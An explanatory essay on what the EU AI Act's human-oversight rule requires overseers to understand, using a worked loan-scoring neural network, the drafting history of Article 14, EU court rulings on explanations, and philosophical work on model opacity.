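# Can human oversight of AI require full understanding of the system?

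## What is being overseen, and what is there to understand?

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), a person called the overseer supervises an AI system while it is in use and has the authority to override its outputs or stop it. For example, a radiologist might notice that a diagnostic program has flagged a healthy scan, and correct the report. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring, deciding and intervening. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

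Many of these systems are neural networks. A training procedure sets the numbers inside a neural network, and when the network is large, not even its makers can fully explain why those numbers produce the outputs they do. How much of a problem this is for oversight depends on what an overseer needs to understand. A loan decision simple enough to work out by hand illustrates most of the possibilities.

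### One applicant, two loan scorers

A bank has to decide whether to lend to someone who earns €30,000 a year and already owes €20,000. Its first scorer consists of rules that a credit officer wrote:

- If yearly income is below €35,000, add 30 points.
- If existing debt is more than half of yearly income, add 40 points.
- Refuse the loan at 50 points or more.

The applicant's income is below the €35,000 threshold and their debt is more than half their income, so the total is 70 points and the bank refuses. The bank can explain in the refusal letter that the income is low and the debt is large for that income. The applicant can dispute either point, and a manager can ask why the threshold is €35,000. This kind of model is symbolic, meaning it computes with statements that people wrote and can read.

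The second scorer is a neural network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Income and debt go in as tens of thousands of euros, so this applicant is a 3 and a 2. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by weights, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. Suppose training has produced these numbers:

$$h_1 = 1.2 \times \text{debt} - 0.4 \times \text{income} + 0.5 = 2.4 - 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7$$

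$$h_2 = 0.7 \times \text{income} + 0.3 \times \text{debt} - 1.6 = 2.1 + 0.6 - 1.6 = 1.1$$

The output unit combines the two:

$$z = 1.5 \times h_1 - 0.9 \times h_2 - 0.6 = 2.55 - 0.99 - 0.6 = 0.96$$

A standard formula, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, then squeezes this into a risk score between 0 and 1, here 0.72. The bank refuses anyone above 0.5.

The verdict is the same, but the refusal letter is now hard to write. The second hidden unit adds most of the applicant's income to some of their debt, a sum lenders have no use for, and a higher value makes the applicant look safer. Its value of 1.1 is neither an amount of money nor a probability. The first hidden unit is slightly easier to interpret, since a generous reader can see it as a rough comparison of debt with a third of income, but the reader has to supply that interpretation. A letter saying that this unit's value was 1.7 would give the applicant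 nothing to dispute.

The nine fixed numbers in the example (six weights and three constants) are the network's parameters, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as numerical components that a model learns from data and that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The values 1.7 and 1.1 are activations, which change from applicant to applicant while the parameters stay the same. Units that work side by side form a layer. The loan network has one hidden layer, while the networks behind current AI products have many, each taking the previous layer's activations as its input.

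Anyone at the bank can read all nine parameters, so secrecy isn't the problem. Zednik (2019), whose *Solving the Black Box Problem* also uses a loan scorer as its main example, points out that developers choose the network's general design, the learning algorithm and the training data, but typically not the final values of the parameters. The credit officer can defend the €35,000 line, but nobody chose the 0.7. Zednik adds that in larger networks the parameters interact in ways that make it almost impossible to follow how an input becomes an output, and that a pattern spread over many parameters often explains the behaviour.

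### A difference of degree

Models that run on learned numbers in this way are non-symbolic. The loan example makes the line between them and symbolic models look sharper than it is.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) proposes a strict test of transparency, which a model passes if a person could take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The loan network passes because its whole calculation took three lines. A rulebook with thousands of interacting rules fails, even though each rule is in plain language. Lipton concludes that unwieldy rule lists and deep decision trees can be less transparent than compact neural networks. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) likewise counts a single-unit network among the models a person can simulate and excludes very long rule systems.

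Even when a system passes that test, a person can follow every step of its computation without knowing what one of the steps is for. Lipton has a separate test for this, decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. The loan network does badly on this second test, even though a schoolchild could run it.

A neural network can also be converted into a rule list. Each hidden unit in the loan network is either at zero or above it, which gives four combinations. Within each combination, the network computes a single weighted sum of income and debt, so the four cases can be written as a list of rules. *NN2Rules* (2022) presents an algorithm that converts trained networks into rules with the same predictions. But the number of possible combinations doubles with every added unit, so 50 hidden units allow more than a quadrillion.

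Some learned models have readable parts from the start. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that early layers in image networks may detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. *An Interpretable Loan Credit Evaluation Method Based on Rule Representation Learner* (2023) describes a loan model that learns its weights from data but attaches them to readable rules. One rule, as expected, counts a credit grade of A in the applicant's favour. Others defy common sense, which shows that a readable rule can still be a poor reason for a lending decision.

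### From nine parameters to a language model

A language model is a far larger network, with billions of parameters compared with the loan network's nine. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which then passes through the layers. Most current models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to let the numbers for one token draw on those for others, so "bank" can have different activations after "river" than after "savings". The network then produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, so a 200-token answer takes 200 runs.

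Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that skips these steps answers "a sugar cube" and then defends that wrong answer line by line. A reasoning model first lists pencil, coffee beans and candle as candidates, compares them with the clues, and chooses coffee beans.

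An "intermediate step" in a language model can therefore be either a set of activations inside the network, as unreadable as the 1.1 above and far more numerous, or a sentence in the chain of thought. These sentences appeal to overseers because they look like reasons. They can also influence the answer, because every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next round. But nothing in the procedure guarantees that the written reasoning matches the computation that determines the answer, and the sugar cube example shows how easily a model can generate a fluent justification for a mistake.

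### Global, local and step explanations

Explaining a model can mean explaining the whole system or a particular output. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report on explainable AI (XAI) by Winston Maxwell and Bruno Dumas for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), calls these global and local explanations. It compares the global documentation that the draft AI Act required to the leaflet in a box of medicine, which lists doses and side effects. A local explanation answers a question such as why a bank denied a particular loan.

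*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines the distinction mathematically. An explanation of a model $f$ is a simpler model that approximates $f$ well. A global explanation must approximate $f$ well over all inputs relevant to the task, while a local explanation must do so only for inputs within some distance $r$ of the case in question.

The loan network shows why the difference matters. For the refused applicant both hidden units are above zero, and for anyone similar the whole network reduces to

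$$z = 1.53 \times \text{debt} - 1.23 \times \text{income} + 1.59.$$

This is a good local explanation. The bank can use it to tell the applicant that, at the same income, a debt below about €13,700 would have secured the loan. But the network gives a customer who earns €50,000 and owes nothing a risk score of 0.09, and the score *falls* to 0.07 if the same customer owes €10,000. The first hidden unit is at zero for this customer, so the score depends only on the second, which lowers it as debt rises. The local explanation is exactly right about the refused applicant but does not reveal this behaviour. The bank would not notice it either while it used the score only to accept or refuse applicants, since both scores are far below 0.5. If it set interest rates by the score, the customer would pay more with no debt than with €10,000 of debt.

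A list of the four cases would be a global explanation, and it would reveal the fault. Such a list is impractical for large networks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says that global explanations of complex deep models are often impossible to give, but that local ones are feasible in "somewhat sound ways".

A "step explanation" states what a single intermediate step computes and how the result affects the output. For example, the second hidden unit adds 0.7 times income to 0.3 times debt and subtracts 1.6, and the result lowers this applicant's $z$ by 0.99. This describes the arithmetic completely but gives the applicant no usable reason. An engineer, however, would learn from it that the weight of 0.3 on debt causes the oddity among richer customers.

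### Who needs to understand, and for what

The applicant and the engineer want different things from the same nine numbers. Zednik builds on this difference and follows the philosopher Paul Humphreys in treating opacity as relative to a person. A system is opaque *to someone* who lacks the knowledge that matters for explaining it. Maxwell and Dumas count four audiences, which are, in short, the developer, the auditor (or regulator or judge), the person affected, and the human operator who oversees the system.

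Developers have to change the system, so they need to know which parts produce which behaviour. They usually work for the provider, the firm that builds and markets the system, and they have time and training. An auditor has to judge whether the system is acceptable. Zednik's example is a lawyer or regulator who must find out whether a loan scorer has learned to associate a foreign place of birth with high risk. The person affected has to decide whether to contest the decision or do something about it. The €13,700 figure is more useful for that than any account of hidden units.

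Overseers work for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which here is the bank. They must decide, often quickly, whether to let an output stand. The closest role in Zednik's scheme is a back-office employee who must know that a score of 0.794 means a relatively high risk. Knowing that is enough to act on the score but hardly enough to oversee it, because an overseer must also be able to suspect that the score is wrong. Zednik argues that for several of the people in the scheme, transparency means understanding the incomes and debts that the variables represent, not the machine's inner workings. This seems right for the applicant but is much less clear for the overseer, and most of the disagreement about oversight starts with whether it applies to them.

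### Approving each decision and monitoring

What the overseer needs also depends on their role in the process. Suppose the bank sends no letter until an employee has signed it. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call this employee a gate, or "human in the loop", because the process yields no decision without them. If the scorer instead sends out its decisions automatically while an employee watches a dashboard and can reverse a refusal or halt the system, that employee is a switch, or "on the loop". The two can look almost alike in practice, as when one system waits for approval and another allows a short time for a veto, but only the second keeps issuing decisions when the employee is away.

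Baum and Laux argue that human oversight, strictly speaking, means having the power to intervene in a system, not having to approve everything it does. Someone who has to approve everything can do so without looking, and their signature then shows only that a person was there. Maxwell and Dumas count both roles as oversight. The dispute is partly about words, because Baum and Laux's conclusion follows from their definition of an overseer as someone prepared and placed to monitor and intervene. They accept that one person may hold both roles, though that person is then checking a process they are part of.

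Monitoring also has weaknesses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that it relies on vigilance, which decays, and needs some signal to tell a bad action from a merely unusual one. The same work calls approval of each action "impossible by construction" for AI agents, systems that plan and act over a long task. Software can ask for permission before every action, so the claim is too strong if taken literally, but it is probably right about approval that involves any thought. For systems too fast to supervise in the moment, Baum and Laux describe a person who sets limits beforehand and revises them after seeing how the system behaves, as when someone adjusts the sensitivity of a car's emergency brake.

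The gate and the switch require different knowledge. The employee who signs each letter looks at one file at a time and might notice that the applicant's debt is €2,000 and that a colleague typed an extra zero. With the right figure, the network's score drops from 0.72 to 0.25, and the employee can catch the error without knowing anything about hidden units. The employee at the dashboard sees hundreds of decisions but few of the files, and needs to know what normal output looks like and where the scorer tends to go wrong. By comparing scores across customers, this employee could find that people without debts get slightly worse scores than people with some. A developer would still have to trace the pattern to the 0.3 in the second hidden unit to correct it.

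## What does the EU AI Act require an overseer to understand?

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that the EU AI Act counts credit scoring as a high-risk use, so the Act's oversight rules cover the employee at the bank's dashboard. The most relevant rule for this employee is Article 14(4)(a), which requires that overseers be able "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to monitor its operation. The European Commission's 2021 draft used "fully understand" instead. Lawmakers evidently gave up on full understanding, but it is less clear what "properly" requires.

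### Who has to do what

Article 14 requires a high-risk system to reach the deployer in a form that enables overseers to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias (people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. This reflects the Act's current text, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the latest changes marked. Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting the requirement, and Article 14 places no direct duty on the overseer. A bank employee who never opens the manual for a scorer therefore does not breach Article 14, though the software firm that sold the bank the scorer breaches the Act if the manual is useless.

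Article 26 requires the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work. The Act's preamble has a similar passage, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, which adds that systems should include mechanisms to help an overseer decide if, when and how to intervene. Constantino (2022), in *Exploring article 14 of the EU AI proposal*, criticised the Commission's draft for putting little emphasis on overseers' own responsibilities. Article 26 only partly addresses this criticism, because its duties fall on the organisation.

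None of these duties binds the bank yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 (A&O Shearman, 2026), but an amending regulation of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The amendment gives "implementation challenges" as the reason for the changes (Council of the EU, 2026). It did not change the wording of Article 14.

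### How "fully" became "properly"

In the proposal the Commission published on 21 April 2021, point (a) required measures that would let an overseer "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of the system and monitor it, so as to spot signs of trouble and deal with them as soon as possible. To become law, the proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where member states' governments vote. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament confirmed its own on 14 June 2023, according to the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*. The Council reported that the two sides agreed on all political issues in a fifth and final round of talks between 6 and 8 December 2023.

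The Council's version of point (a) required overseers to be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, with no adverb before "understand". Parliament wanted them to "be aware of and sufficiently understand" the "relevant" capacities and limitations. The negotiators kept "relevant" but replaced "sufficiently" with "properly".

The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a table in which 17 governments comment on the Commission's draft, contains some likely reasons for dropping "fully". Denmark supported human oversight, which it took to mean the ability to intervene and reverse outputs, but found it unclear how anyone would comply with the article. It thought providers would find it difficult to design measures that let overseers fully understand a system's capacities and limitations, since their understanding also depends on their own competence. For example,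 the firm that sells the loan scorer can write an accurate manual, but it does not choose the bank's employees.

Spain went further, commenting that fully understanding a system could be impossible and proposing "adequately" in place of "fully". But its redraft would also have required overseers to have sufficient training and to understand the impacts that might arise in each use. Finland asked what "full understanding" meant and how it related to the system's intended purpose. Malta did not mention the word "fully" but asked for more balanced terms, because it feared that the demands on overseers' authority and competence could be disproportionate.

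Sweden also sent a redraft of point (a), but a plain-text copy of the table doesn't show what it changed. The Council of the EU (2021) had asked delegations to copy the Commission's sentences and strike through what they wanted to remove, and the plain text loses the strikethrough. Spain's version therefore reads "fully adequately understand", and a French one reads "at least two one natural persons". Sweden's version is identical to the Commission's, so Sweden presumably deleted something, most obviously "fully" but possibly "as soon as possible". The public version of the table also replaces several passages with the word "DELETED", one of them right beside point (a), so other governments may have objected too.

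Denmark's and Spain's objections lead to different standards. If the problem is that providers cannot control who oversees the system, the law could still require complete information and leave the deployer to find someone who can understand it. If the problem is that nobody can fully understand the system, even the best overseer's understanding will have gaps, and lawmakers have to decide which gaps are acceptable. The adopted text fits both objections. The provider only has to enable understanding, which limits its task to what it can supply, and the overseer only has to understand the relevant capacities and limitations, which allows for gaps. The published comments do not establish which objection persuaded the Council.

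### Portugal's opposite worry

Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and it calls for "an appropriate type and degree" of transparency. Commenting on the draft in the Council of the EU table, Portugal warned that such expressions would probably leave providers a great deal of discretion in evaluating their own transparency. Belgium observed in the same table that, for most high-risk systems, the assessment a provider must complete before selling seems to be a self-assessment. If so, the loan scorer's maker would decide how much transparency was sufficient and certify that it had supplied that much.

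Both expressions are still in Article 13, and "properly", "relevant", "appropriate" and "proportionate" in the final Article 14 also require judgement. A provider could not easily have weakened "fully" by defining it loosely, but this advantage was probably small, because if every provider fails a standard, an authority cannot use it to tell careful providers from careless ones. Providers also do not have the final say, because Article 13 sets minimum contents for the instructions for use, and Article 16 requires them to demonstrate that their systems conform when a national authority makes a reasoned request.

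Portugal did not ask for a stronger adverb either, but it wanted a definition of effective oversight, along with training, record-keeping and later reviews at the organisation using the system. It also wanted that organisation to be able to show that its decisions did not come from overconfidence in the system. It warned that human supervision does not solve every problem and must not legitimise systems that nobody should use.

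### "Capacities and limitations"

Every version of point (a) requires the overseer to understand the system's capacities and limitations. Spain's comment was about fully understanding *a system*, which the Commission had not asked for.

Article 14 does not define "capacities and limitations", but Article 13 is a good guide. The instructions for use must describe the system's "characteristics, capabilities and limitations of performance". These include its intended purpose, its tested accuracy and anything known to affect it, and foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. When appropriate, they also include its performance for particular groups of people and the input data it needs. Nearly everything on this list concerns the system's inputs, its outputs, and how often the outputs are right, and the list does not mention weights or hidden units.

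A good manual for the loan network would therefore warn that the risk score of some richer customers falls as their debt rises. The dashboard employee can understand and use that warning without knowing what hidden units are. The provider has to discover the problem first, which it could do by examining the hidden units or by running the scorer on a grid of incomes and debts.

Spain still had a point, because fully understanding a system's limitations means knowing every kind of case where it fails. When the only inputs are income and debt, the provider can compute the score for every realistic pair. Nobody can do this for a language model, whose possible inputs are all the texts anyone might type. Full knowledge of its limitations might therefore require nearly full knowledge of the model.

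The adopted text fits the narrower reading of the article, on which capacities and limitations are matters of behaviour, better than a broader one. Article 13 requires a system's "operation" to be transparent, which could cover what happens between input and output, but it ties transparency to interpreting and using the output. The Commission's draft of Article 14 mentioned "the characteristics of the system" among the things overseers should take into account when interpreting its output. The adopted version dropped the characteristics from that provision and kept only the interpretation tools and methods available.

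### "Properly"

"Fully" and "sufficiently" describe how much somebody understands, while "properly" also describes whether their understanding is correct. For example, the dashboard employee might take a score of 0.72 to mean that 72 out of 100 such applicants will fail to repay. That is a mistake unless the provider has checked the scores against real repayment records, and an employee who makes it does not properly understand the system, even if they have memorised the rest of the manual.

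The word can also mean "suitably", which is closer to Spain's "adequately". With either meaning, a court would need a purpose against which to judge the overseer's understanding. The rest of paragraph 4 provides a plausible one, since the overseer has to monitor the system, interpret its output, and override or stop it when necessary. The employee's understanding would fail this test if it left them unable to suspect a wrong score, however accurate it was otherwise.

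The negotiators also softened the clause on monitoring. In the Commission's draft, overseers had to understand and monitor the system "so that" they could detect and address signs of anomalies as soon as possible. The adopted text requires them to be able to monitor it "in view of" detecting and addressing anomalies. Detection is now an aim of the monitoring, so a missed anomaly would be weaker evidence that the provider broke the rule.

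### "Relevant", "appropriate" and "proportionate"

The article does not specify what the capacities and limitations must be relevant to. The best clue is in its second paragraph, which requires oversight to aim at preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that arise when someone uses the system for its intended purpose or misuses it in a reasonably foreseeable way. This partly answers Finland's question about the intended purpose.

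This means that what is relevant can change with how the bank uses the scorer. The oddity among richer customers becomes relevant only if the bank starts to set interest rates by the score. Even if the provider sold the scorer only for accepting and refusing applicants, it should probably mention the problem, because a bank with a risk score for every customer will be tempted to set rates by it, which makes the misuse foreseeable.

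The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to all five abilities in paragraph 4. The Commission's draft already had "as appropriate to the circumstances". The adopted text added proportionality, so the burden of achieving an understanding matters as well as its usefulness. The adopted article also requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use.

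These qualifiers can raise the standard as well as lower it. A scorer that sends out refusals by itself has more autonomy than one that advises an employee, so its overseers should be able to understand more about where it goes wrong. Paragraph 1 also sets a minimum by requiring that people can oversee the system effectively. A provider could hardly argue that it was proportionate to leave overseers with no understanding because a manual was expensive to write.

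### Does any duty reach the intermediate steps?

In the Council of the EU table, Spain suggested that Article 13 should require high-risk systems to inform users about the "rules, instructions and mechanisms" behind their outputs. Spain also thought full understanding could be impossible, but the two positions are consistent because someone can know a mechanism in outline. The adopted Article 13 doesn't include this duty. It requires the instructions for use to describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. That is closer to a local explanation than to a step explanation, and the words "where applicable" suggest that some systems will have no such ability to describe.

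Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that authorities and deployers can trace how the systems functioned. Its most detailed requirements concern remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Logs for these systems must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. None of this information comes from inside the model. For an AI agent that carries out a long task, an authority could argue that relevant events include each web search or payment. The logs would then include some of the agent's intermediate output, but not the model's internal activations.

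The Act's strictest oversight duty applies to the same biometric systems, and it too concerns the output. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, except in some policing, migration, border control and asylum cases. France and Spain thought one person was enough. Portugal wanted separate assessments because two people looking at the same screen would add little. Someone checking an identification in the street does not need to know how the model compares faces.

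Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output has the right to an explanation from the deployer. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role in the decision procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, but only where EU law does not already provide it elsewhere. Someone refused a loan could learn that the bank used a scoring system, that an employee reviewed the result, and that debt relative to income was decisive. It would be a stretch to read "main elements of the decision" as meaning the steps of the network's computation.

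### What the Court of Justice decided about steps

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, also gives people a right to an explanation. The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, and under Schönherr's *AI-Act Draft* (2024), a copy of the nearly final text, people keep their rights over solely automated decisions. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a person subject to such a decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". This rule may still apply to the bank when an employee signs the refusal letter. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself when the lender draws strongly on it.

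The Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns what that information must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also disclosed a score that, despite the refusal, indicated very good credit standing. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough.

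When CK tried to enforce that ruling, a court in Vienna asked an expert what information the agency had to give her. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her on each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have had to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. For the loan network, the equivalent would be sending the applicant the nine parameters and three equations, with other customers' scores for comparison.

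The Court of Justice of the EU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor "the detailed description of all the steps" would meet that requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company must explain its operations even if they are complex. For profiling of this kind, the Court said the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. According to the Court's press release, the aim is to enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

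On this view, the bank could satisfy the refused applicant with the figure from the local explanation, a debt below about €13,700 at the same income. That explanation mentions no intermediate steps, but the Court did not reject steps as such. It required an explanation that the person can use. A letter listing the steps in the bank's hand-written rules would be short and clear. The network's three equations are also short, but an applicant could do nothing with them, and the same would be true of a list of steps for most networks.

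The words "actually applied" mean that a plausible account of the score isn't enough if the scorer worked differently, so somebody at the agency has to know the procedure well enough to describe it truthfully. The judgment also allows a judge to receive details that CK may not, such as the formula. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

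The ruling should not be applied directly to overseers. The Court was interpreting a right that lets people contest decisions about themselves, and it valued brevity because those people are usually laypeople. An overseer has training, sees many cases, and is supposed to notice errors that the affected person cannot. A description of steps that would be useless to CK might help trained employees, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* neither requires nor rules out giving them one.

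### "Comprehensive" and "full"

If "fully understand" is too strict a standard, a natural compromise would be comprehensive understanding, which covers every aspect that matters for the task without explaining every detail. The bank employee would know about all the kinds of error that could harm an applicant, but not why each weight has its value. The German words for these two standards are *vollständig* (with no part missing) and *umfassend* (broad in coverage).

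This contrast is an interpretation, not an established legal rule. Article 14 does not use the word "comprehensive", and the Act defines neither term. The two words overlap considerably in ordinary English, so a lawmaker who relied on the difference would have to spell it out. The German version alone could not settle the matter either. The Court of Justice of the EU found that the language versions of the GDPR used words for "meaningful" with different shades of meaning, such as useful, relevant and important, and it treated these meanings as complementary.

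Two provisions of the Act do fit the interpretation. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, Article 11 requires technical documentation to give authorities, "in a clear and comprehensive form", the information they need to assess whether the system complies. What the documentation must cover therefore depends on that purpose, and small firms may supply the required elements in a simplified way. Article 13 requires instructions for use to be both "concise" and "complete". Instructions that gave every detail of a large network could not be concise, so "complete" must mean something like covering what deployers need. Finland had asked for these terms to be clarified, but the adopted article does not define them.

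The judgment on credit scoring comes closest to drawing the distinction. The Court summarised the Vienna court's question as whether CK could demand an "exhaustive explanation" of the procedure and principles applied to her data. In its answer, the Court repeated much of the question but replaced "exhaustive" with a requirement for relevant information in a concise and intelligible form. Elsewhere, it held that the right covers *all* relevant information about the procedure and principles. An explanation can therefore include everything relevant and still omit most of the steps.

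The judgment uses the phrase "fully to understand" in a passage on the GDPR's transparency rules, where it means that the person must be able to fully understand the information the company provides. The refused applicant can fully understand a letter that gives a debt limit of €13,700, even if no one at the bank fully understands the scorer that produced it.

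## What would full understanding of a model be?

Whether Spain was right that fully understanding a system could be impossible depends on what "fully" means. It could mean having all the information about a model, being able to work through its computation, grasping a shorter account that leaves nothing out, or being able to predict everything the model will do. These standards hardly differ for the loan network, because anyone with its nine parameters can do the sums in a minute, reduce them to four cases, and check the score for every realistic applicant. In larger networks, someone can meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

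### Having all the information

A company that has trained a network has its code and weights, and can record any activation. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) accept that this is a complete description of the network, but they know nobody who feels they understand how the processing works. No one could tell them how a network recognises a cat, except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic.

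Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, illustrates the same problem with an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and nobody could find turbulence or temperature in it without already having those concepts.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers can measure, replicate and manipulate a language model's training and internal operations far more precisely than a brain's. Yet it calls the field that studies these operations "pre-paradigmatic" because the field has many intriguing results but little agreement on an overall framework. So even with nearly unlimited data about a model, researchers still disagree about what an understanding of it should include.

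### A chip that researchers could measure completely

It is hard to judge how much complete data helps when nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem by studying a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502. It was the processor in the Apple I and, in a near-identical version, an early Atari games console. Another team had chemically removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A simulator based on this map could start up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second, covering every wire and transistor.

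Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain and the games as its behaviour, and applied standard methods from neuroscience. They removed transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study damage to parts of a brain. Of these removals, 1,565 made no difference and 1,560 stopped all three games. Some others stopped only one game, although the transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, and have no special connection with any game. A researcher could therefore wrongly conclude from the removals that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong.

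The other methods also found patterns that were real but unhelpful:

- The activity of a few transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Jonas and Kording knew that the five they displayed had no direct role in setting it.
- A statistical test of whether one region's past activity helps predict another's got some connections right. In Pitfall, it missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds results, on the chip's other small stores of data.
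- An analysis that boiled all the transistor activity down to six signals picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Knowing that these signals exist does little to explain how the chip processes information.

None of this produced the account that electrical engineering students learn. In that account, the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then changes its internal state or interacts with the outside world. To add two numbers, it activates an arithmetic unit made of small adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording present this as a full understanding of a processor, and it largely ignores what individual transistors do.

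The study shows that people can have a complete record of a fairly small system and still miss how it works. The chip was arguably an easy case, because its designers had given it an organisation to find. Nobody designed the arrangement of weights in a trained network, which may be much less tidy. But the study doesn't prove that similar methods must fail on neural networks. It covered only the start-up of three games and used classic neuroscience methods, not those since developed for language models. Jonas and Kording also think the removals would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation.

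### Working through the computation by hand

Lipton proposed that "for a model to be fully understood", a person must be able to step through every calculation in reasonable time. Researchers still use this test. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can work through them. The loan network needs six multiplications and six additions before the final formula, which take 12 seconds at one operation a second.

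GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 1.5 billion parameters. Each weight again takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, so one run of the network, which produces one token, takes about 3 billion operations. At one a second, this comes to

$$\frac{2 \times 1.5 \times 10^{9} \text{ seconds}}{3.15 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds per year}} \approx 95 \text{ years}.$$

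That is 95 years without sleep for a single token, and 19,000 years for an answer of 200 tokens. Someone working 1,800 hours a year for 40 years would finish less than a tenth of the first token. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and would take about 25,700 years per token.

Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that, given human limits, people could disagree about it by only several orders of magnitude. If ten minutes is reasonable, GPT-2 exceeds the limit by a factor of five million. He also notes that a large model can be quick to run. For example, a decision tree may have thousands of branches, but each case follows only one. Many recent language models use only some of their parameters for each token. But even if a model used 1% as many parameters as Llama, a person would need more than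 250 years to work through each token.

A million perfectly coordinated people, each doing 3,000 operations, could compute a GPT-2 token in 50 minutes, but none of them would know why the model produced that token rather than another.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel makes a related criticism of hand simulation in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. She argues that someone who checked every step might still not understand how the steps interact or how much each contributed to the result. Following the path from one input to one output isn't enough either, since a program might then count as transparent just because someone could follow a path straight to an error message. Following every path would be a better test, but nobody can do that when the number of possible inputs is unlimited.

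Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because they are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand. Creel replies that the real obstacle is the size of the task, not the speed, since people can examine the logs after a fast program has finished.

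As in Article 14, a lot depends on the word "relevant". Humphreys says that relevance varies with the kind of process, and that one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention. GPT-2 is essentially opaque to everyone if every multiplication in it is relevant, but it may not be if an overseer needs only certain facts about its behavior. Humphreys also accepts that new mathematics could remove some opacity by replacing a long simulation with a solvable formula. The loan network's four weighted sums do this on a small scale. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, in which case people can reduce it without eliminating it.

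### A shorter account that leaves nothing out

The engineering student's account of the processor is short because the chip's design is repetitive. Whether a trained network has an equally short account depends on what it has learned. Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Go has perhaps $10^{1600}$ reasonably probable games, and people have long tried to distil it into instructional books without much success. Any short list of rules for Go omits much that would help a player improve.

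The number of games can't be the whole explanation, because the school method for long multiplication is short but covers infinitely many problems. Lillicrap and Kording argue more convincingly that most of the information in a network comes from a complicated world. Their example is that balloons may be rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. These facts don't follow from any general principle, so a model has to store them to use them, and a complete account of the model would have to list them. They add that researchers could not easily compress networks for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and that even the compressed networks were unreadable.

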